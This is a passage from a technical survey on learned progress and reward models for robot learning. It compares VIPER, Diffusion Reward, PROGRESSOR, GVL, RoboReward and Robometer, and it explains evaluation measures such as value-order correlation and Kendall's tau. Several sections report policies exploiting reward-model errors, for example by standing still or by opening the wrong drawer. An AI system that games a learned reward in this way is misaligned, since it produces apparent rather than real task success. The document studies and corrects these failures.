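The most probable behaviour can be quite different from typical expert behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has about 600 heads, with a log-probability of

600 ln 0.6 + 400 ln 0.4 = −673.

The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of −511, but it almost never occurs. An agent that could choose the outcome of each flip and was rewarded only for the sequence's probability would always choose heads.

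VIPER's objective therefore adds entropy, which rewards varied behaviour. If the agent always chooses heads, its average reward per flip is −0.511 plus an entropy of 0. If it matches the expert by choosing heads 60% of the time, its average reward is −0.673 plus an entropy of 0.673, which gives the highest possible total, 0. In practice, Escontrela and colleagues replace the entropy with a bonus for exploring, and the policies' behaviour collapsed without it.

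#### Standing still and unfamiliar scores

Standing still was a recurring problem. In the manipulation demonstrations, the arm accelerates slowly, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the next frame looks unchanged nine times out of ten, a still step earns a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.105, while a step that starts to move earns ln 0.1 = −2.30. Policies trained this way rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model only every fourth frame, which made the arm's movement easier to see. In the control tasks, policies trained with a different prediction model often ended up in a stationary pose that the model scored highly.

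Another failure came from an irrelevant detail, the scoreboard in the game Pong. In the expert videos, the opponent never scores. When the opponent scored during policy training, the scoreboard showed a number missing from the demonstrations, and the agent began to play more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard while training the video model generally made the policies more stable. The designers could fix this problem because they had watched a policy fail and could identify the cause. Even if a model is frozen during each training run, they can still change it between runs.

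#### Rewarding predictable situations

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that VIPER's reward drops on expert videos outside the training set, even though the behaviour in them is just as good. Their method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They found that the model's predictions vary less after expert-like frames than after unfamiliar ones, so their reward is the negative of the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next frame is given the previous ones. The reward is therefore higher when the predictions vary less.

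For example, suppose the model gives one possible next frame a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. If the agent sees the second one, VIPER's reward is ln 0.01 = −4.6. The entropy reward is

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 = −0.056,

whichever frame the agent sees. This makes the reward more tolerant of new but valid behaviour. It also means that leaving the expert's path costs nothing until the unusual frame becomes part of the history that the model uses for its next prediction. If the model then remains confident, the error may cost very little.

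Measurements of the model's predictions partly support the idea. The average visual difference between generated images was 0.017 after expert frames, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.065 when three quarters were, but it fell slightly to 0.060 when all the actions were random. The measure separates experts from poor policies on average, but it doesn't reliably rank poor policies.

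Huang and colleagues combine the entropy reward with an exploration bonus and a true success signal, which they call crucial because learning complex tasks can otherwise stall. In nearly all tasks, the exploration bonus has a weight of 0.95 and the entropy reward 0.05. In tests on two robot-hand tasks, much higher and much lower exploration weights both worked worse. With too little exploration, policies may get stuck in behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favours.

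The combination did 38% better than the best competing method on seven Meta-World tasks and 35% better on three tasks with the robot hand. In the same comparison, policies trained on the success signal alone made progress on easier tasks, such as reaching a position, but struggled on harder ones, such as opening a door with the robot hand. The learned reward therefore helped most where success was hard to find by chance. The frozen model also helped policies learn five Meta-World tasks that were not in its training videos.

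VIPER did worse here than the method with an updated discriminator, whereas Escontrela and colleagues reported the opposite. Huang and colleagues suspect that VIPER's rewards varied so much in size that they outweighed the exploration bonus, and standardizing the rewards did improve VIPER's performance. Scaling can therefore change which method looks better, even when the reward models stay the same.

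### Frozen rewards for recorded data

A test of a frozen reward is much easier to pass when the policy cannot act on the reward's errors. The *PROGRESSOR* preprint includes such a test on a real robot arm. The researchers trained their progress model on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of videos that people filmed in their kitchens with head-mounted cameras. They also inserted frames from unrelated videos as synthetic negatives, with a progress label of −1. They then froze the model without training it on any robot data. They used push-back only in simulation.

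For each of four tasks, the researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed attempts by a robot that a person steered remotely. In the failed attempts to open a drawer, for example, the gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres. They trained a policy to copy the recorded actions, but multiplied the error for each action by a weight,

e^(0.1r),

where r is the frozen model's reward for the current frame. The policy should therefore learn more from the parts of a recording that make progress.

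An overestimate does limited damage in this setup. If the model scores a frame with a missed handle one point too high, that frame's action gets e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as much weight. The policy cannot create more such frames, because the recordings are fixed. In online training, the same error could lead the policy to spend most of its time in states like that one.

On average, weighting with PROGRESSOR led to higher success rates than weighting with three other models or copying all actions equally. One of those models, GVL, uses a large vision-language model to put shuffled frames in order. *PROGRESSOR* reports that GVL did about as well on closing a drawer and placing a cup in a box, but much worse on opening the drawer and pushing a block. The frozen model also gave lower average rewards to the parts of the failed recordings where the robot went wrong. So a model trained on human videos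 can detect some real robot failures, including a missed handle.

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so if two methods each succeed about half the time, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The weights vary surprisingly little. A successful action would count twice as much as a failed one only if their rewards differed by 6.9, but true progress differs by at most 1. The uncertainty term can widen the gap, and the training code may rescale the rewards, but the paper doesn't explain how such small differences in weight led to a large advantage.

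### Reusing a reward trained alongside another policy

A designer could also try to combine the benefits of both approaches by updating a reward model while training one policy, then freezing it and using it to train another. McKinney and colleagues found that the frozen model can fail to train the second policy even when the first policy does well, although the model has already been trained on many of the first policy's failures.

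In one study, researchers learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. A computer program compared pairs of short clips from the first policy, usually preferring the one with the higher true reward, and the reward model learned to predict these choices. As the policy improved, the researchers added new clips from it to the training data. They then froze the reward model, trained a new policy on it from random initial parameters and measured the new policy's true return.

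In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot learned to run forward. The researchers varied how long the first policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but always used 2,000 comparisons. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies per model. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest the data is the cause. With 8 million steps, the first policy was soon running well, so nearly all the clips showed good behaviour. With 1 million steps, the clips covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. A new policy starts out moving at random, so a reward model trained on few examples of bad behaviour guides it poorly. A progress model trained only on expert demonstrations has the same gap. But longer training did not have this effect in a small grid world, so the result may not be general.

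A second grid world, with two rooms, shows the errors more directly. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes scored states there higher than any in the inner room. As a result, some new policies had returns close to zero, much worse than the first policy's. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the policy that had produced its reward. The five models made different errors in the outer room, so their average had less extreme scores there. Averaging would not have helped if all five had learned the same spurious cue.

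Progress models with online refinement could have similar problems. PROGRESSOR's push-back uses recent rollouts, so once the policy stops closing the gripper beside the handle, the updates no longer include images of that mistake. Training on similar-looking expert frames may then raise the scores of those images again. This would not harm the trained policy, which no longer makes the mistake, but a new policy that made it would again be scored too highly. *PROGRESSOR* does not report training a second policy on the final reward model.

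A frozen discriminator can also fail to reward progress. If a policy matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 in every state they visit, so GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is 0.69 in all of them. A new policy trained on that frozen reward would get the same reward in each of these states, however close it is to the goal. A progress term would still distinguish them, which is one advantage of methods like Rank2Reward.

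A learned reward can sometimes be reused to train a new policy. McKinney and colleagues cite a 2020 inverse reinforcement learning method by Ni and colleagues that learned rewards from demonstrations. New policies trained on those rewards matched the expert. McKinney and colleagues also note that *Random Expert Distillation* avoids the problem because it needs only expert data, not a first policy. A progress model trained only on demonstrations has the same advantage, since its errors don't depend on which states an earlier policy visited. However, it keeps all the errors that an earlier policy could have helped correct.

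## How are progress rewards tested, and how do large robot reward models fare?

A designer who freezes a reward model needs to find its errors before training the policy. The usual test is value-order correlation (VOC), which measures whether predicted progress rises through expert videos that the model did not train on. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced VOC because training a policy for every task and robot would have been impractical.

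### Value-order correlation

VOC is the rank correlation between the predictions and the order of the frames. With Spearman's version, for a video of n frames without tied predictions,

VOC = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a frame's position in the video and its position when the frames are sorted by predicted progress. A VOC of 1 means that the two orders match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

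Suppose an expert opens a drawer in five frames, with true progress of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In a failed attempt, the arm stops moving after frame 2. A "clock model" ignores the images and outputs the number of frames so far divided by five. An "image model" uses the images but puts two of the expert's frames in the wrong order.

| Frame | Expert video: clock model | Expert video: image model | Stalled attempt: true progress | Stalled attempt: clock model | Stalled attempt: image model |
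|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The clock model has a VOC of 1. The image model's VOC is 1 − 6 × 2/120 = 0.9, because two frames are each one place out of position. But the clock model gives the stalled attempt a final score of 1, as it would any stalled attempt of this length, while the image model's final score is only 0.1 too high.

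Ma and colleagues found that real models can behave like the clock model. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), asks a general vision-language model to estimate the percentage of a task completed in each of 30 video frames. When they supplied the frames in order, the estimates tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did, and the VOC scores of successful and failed attempts had nearly the same distribution. GVL therefore shuffles all the frames except the first. With shuffling, the scores for failures spread out much more. Classifying an attempt as successful if its VOC was at least 0.5 was then correct 71% of the time on six simulated tasks.

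A model that takes single images can get a perfect VOC for the wrong reason, even though it cannot count frames. For example, a model that measures only the gripper's distance from the cabinet correctly orders the frames of a drawer being pulled open, and the right-and-down score does the same for the expert's route through the maze. Liu and colleagues report that TimeRewarder had a higher VOC than VIP and GVL on new expert videos. This shows that TimeRewarder generalises to other successes, but the test doesn't measure how it scores failures.

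VOC also doesn't account for the size of the predictions. Scores of 0.1, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 1 have a perfect rank correlation, although nearly all the predicted progress comes in the last step. Some researchers instead use Pearson correlation, which measures how close the predictions are to a straight line. It would be 0.73 here. Published VOC figures are therefore not always comparable.

If the expert drops a cup and picks it up again, a correct model's predicted progress should fall and then recover, which can give the model a low VOC. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore computes VOC only on successes without retries and tests separately whether predictions drop and rebound around a retry. Ma and colleagues say VOC is also poorly suited to repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring, where there may be no single correct order.

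A low VOC is still a useful sign that GVL's predictions may not help training. Ma and colleagues used these predictions to weight the actions in recordings of seven real robot tasks, then trained policies to copy the weighted actions. The weighting made results worse on only two tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears, which had the lowest VOC scores (0.09 and 0.19). However, each task had only ten trials, and the policies learned from fixed recordings of successes, so the experiment didn't test whether policies would exploit high scores on failures.

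### Tests that include failures

Other tests can detect some of the errors that VOC misses, but each has gaps of its own.

| Test | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VOC on new expert videos | Progress that does not rise on unfamiliar successes | All errors on failed attempts |
| Ranking attempts by outcome | Failures that score higher than successes | Errors on a small group of failures, or on kinds of failure missing from the test |
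| Scoring near-misses | Almost-finished attempts scored as finished | Errors on failures that are not near-misses |
| Inspecting the highest-scoring states | Overrated states that the search reaches | Overrated states that only a later policy reaches |
| Training a new policy | Errors that keep this policy from succeeding | Exploitation that increases along with success |

#### Ranking attempts

A common measure for ranking attempts is Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of attempts at the same task, counts how many pairs the model orders correctly and incorrectly, and computes

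τ = (correct pairs − incorrect pairs) / all pairs.

One failure, one partial success and one full success form three pairs. A model that orders all three pairs correctly has a τ of 1, while a model that swaps two neighbours has a τ of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The clock model gives attempts of the same length the same final score, so if all three are equally long, every pair is a tie and τ is 0, despite the model's perfect VOC.

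An average over all failures can hide the ones that matter most, as it did with the wrong-drawer failures of Luo and colleagues. If accuracy is how often a random success outscores a random failure, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, then

overall accuracy = λ × accuracy on wrong-drawer failures + (1 − λ) × accuracy on other failures.

For the starting policy, λ was about 0.17, and Robometer's accuracy on the other failures was about 0.91. Its overall accuracy would therefore have fallen only from 0.85 to 0.76 even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success. In a second study, which included attempts by trained policies, successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 37.2% of the time, but the overall accuracy was still 0.813.

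Designers can reduce this problem by reporting each kind of failure separately. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark of simulated and real attempts, includes three types of video that start with the same kind of mistake. In the first, the robot carries on without correcting the mistake. In the second, it corrects the mistake, and in the third, it tries to but fails. A model that raises its score for any corrective movement would do badly on the third type. The benchmark also has videos of robots completing subtasks in a different but valid order, which can expose scores that are too low.

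#### Scoring near-misses

A near-miss test compares the model's score with a person's. The usual summary is the mean absolute error, which does not distinguish overestimation from underestimation. Suppose a person scores half the test videos as failures, with a 1 out of 5, and half as successes, with a 5. A model that overestimates every failure as a 3 but scores every success correctly has a mean absolute error of 1, and so does a model that scores every failure correctly but underestimates every success as a 3. Reporting the average signed error on failures would show that only the first model overestimates them.

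#### Searching for high scores

A researcher can look at whatever the model scores highest instead of choosing failures in advance. Singh and colleagues did this by asking a person to label the states that their classifier rated most likely to be successes.

Luo and colleagues propose a related check before policy training. They group the starting policy's attempts by outcome and compare each group's average score with the average for the attempts it could replace. An outcome that scores higher than these alternatives should become more common during training. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they tried it. However, someone must first recognise the different outcomes, and the check can't reveal a failure that the starting policy never produces.

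#### Training a new policy

Training a policy on the reward and measuring the policy's true success is the test closest to the reward's real use. But *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the starting policy, exploration and the training algorithm. Even if the policy succeeds, the reward may be wrong in many states. The survey by Zhang and colleagues likewise notes that a reward can be useful without being an accurate estimate of progress. Exploitation of the reward can also rise along with success, so to detect it researchers have to count how often each kind of failure occurs.

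### Large models without labelled robot failures

Models such as Rank2Reward learn a reward for a single task. General-purpose reward models instead take a video and a written instruction, so one model can score videos of many tasks and robots. According to *SARM2* (2026), models that divide a task into stages, as *SARM* does, are accurate but need annotations for every task, while general vision-language models are too coarse for long, detailed tasks.

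GVL has no robot-specific training. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a general reward model on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested GVL, Robo-Dopamine and a version of ReWiND, the model trained on rewound clips, against human judgement. They say all three use general pretraining, rules of thumb or altered successes in place of real robot failures. The test videos came from RoboArena, where people score real robots running different policies. The table gives the share of pairs that the models ranked in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would be right half the time.

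| Kind of task | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 72–77% |
| Reorienting an object, pouring | low to mid 60s |
| Using a tool | 52–62% |

The models' scores matched human judgments least on tasks where the way the robot does the job matters most. In one of the researchers' own videos, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

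These examples are direct evidence of overestimation, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues ranked each attempt by the sum of its scores over time, which can favour long attempts. For example, a success that averages 0.5 over 50 steps totals 25, so it ranks below a failure that averages 0.3 over 100 steps and totals 30. If the attempts differed in length, some of the disagreement could come from summing the scores rather than from the scores themselves.

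### RoboReward and its artificial near-misses

Some newer models train on labelled failures as well as expert demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to give a whole attempt a single score from 1 to 5. Their training data had 45,072 examples from two sources. Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations, supplied successes, and RoboArena supplied both successes and real failures with human scores.

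Lee and colleagues also turned successes into artificial failures. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. A separate model checked the resulting labels.

RoboRewardBench has 2,831 attempts with labels checked by people. The larger RoboReward model had a mean absolute error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models tested, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. But RoboReward's errors varied widely between datasets, reaching 1.394 on one set of videos of a two-armed robot.

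To see which training data mattered, Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller RoboReward model without some of the artificial failures.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The real failures from RoboArena were not enough for the model to do well on other robots and scenes, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the data coming from a single type of robot. The artificial failures did not improve scores on RoboArena's real attempts. RoboArena contributes only about one twentieth of the overall figure, and the rest comes from datasets whose failures were made with the same kinds of alteration as the training examples. The large overall improvement therefore shows that training on altered successes helps a model score altered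 successes, but it is much weaker evidence about real failures such as dropped objects and missed grasps.

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward to train policies on a real robot arm, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
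| Human | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policies here. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's eventual performance. But later tests of RoboReward showed that accuracy on a fixed set of attempts does not ensure that a policy will avoid the model's remaining errors.

### Robometer and real failures

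Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used more than a million videos from 21 types of robot and from people. The collection includes failed attempts by robots. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, so Robometer does not need such labels. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

The progress part trains the network on labels that rise evenly through expert videos. The preference part trains it to predict which of two videos shows the task done better, for example when one shows a success and the other a failure on the same instruction. If the network gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9, the loss for that pair is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The success part trains the network to recognise when the task is finished.

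Robometer predicts progress and preferences with separate output layers, so training on a comparison between a success and an unlabelled failure affects the failure's progress score only indirectly, through the layers that both outputs share. Rewound clips and videos with the wrong instruction have progress labels, so they affect the score directly.

Liang and colleagues used 976 new videos from three institutions to test how much each part contributes. The last column shows how much higher the final score was, on average, for successes than for failures.

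| Training | VOC (Pearson) | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons but no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changed, although the model became much better at ranking failures. If there were no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 66% to 82%. Most of this improvement came from adding comparisons, before the model trained on any real failures. (The paper is inconsistent about which versions had the failures removed, but this is the most natural reading.)

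In a smaller, more clearly described simulation experiment, adding comparisons to 1,709 successful demonstrations raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failures raised it to 0.92. The failures also more than doubled the training data, so some of the gain from adding them may be due to the larger dataset. The results also depended on the network. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pretrained vision-language model with an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, τ fell to −0.14, even with the failures in the training data.

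They also compared Robometer with other models on the new videos. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image it was designed to use, which may have lowered its scores.

| Model | VOC (Pearson) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

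VOC and Kendall's τ can also rank models differently. After Liang and colleagues trained a general vision-language model on a dataset of robot failures and corrections, it had a VOC of 0.727 but a τ of only 0.102. Robometer, without any training on that dataset, had a lower VOC (0.652) but a higher τ (0.436). Training Robometer on the dataset raised its τ to 0.802, so even a model already trained on many failures can improve a lot by training on the kinds it will be tested on.

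On a real robot arm, training a policy with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the 30-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points. Liang and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. This reinforced the mistake, even though RoboReward had been trained on both real failures and videos paired with the wrong instruction.

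### The errors that remain

Scale and failure data reduce overestimation, but the evidence so far suggests that it persists on failures that are harder to detect. Robometer corrected some of RoboReward's errors with wrong objects, but it made the same kind of error in Luo and colleagues' drawer task. Its training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but most of these mismatches are probably easier to detect than opening the drawer above the correct one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not cover rare, subtle or task-specific failures. Robometer also cannot measure contact forces, so it may miss a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

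Newer methods try to make failure data cover more of these cases. *DenseReward* (2026) disturbs a simulated robot while it performs a task and labels its progress at every step. This produces real physical failures, unlike rewinding or cutting a successful video. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains its model on the moments in failed and imperfect attempts when progress stalls, goes backward or recovers. Both still depend on which failures the researchers create or record, and a policy trained on the resulting reward may fail in other ways.

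A designer who knows which error a policy will exploit may be able to correct it without more failure data. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, then scored the new images with Robometer. Robometer no longer scored opening the wrong drawer as progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true completion signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original scores. The method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it would not fix the score when the gripper closes beside the handle of the correct drawer.
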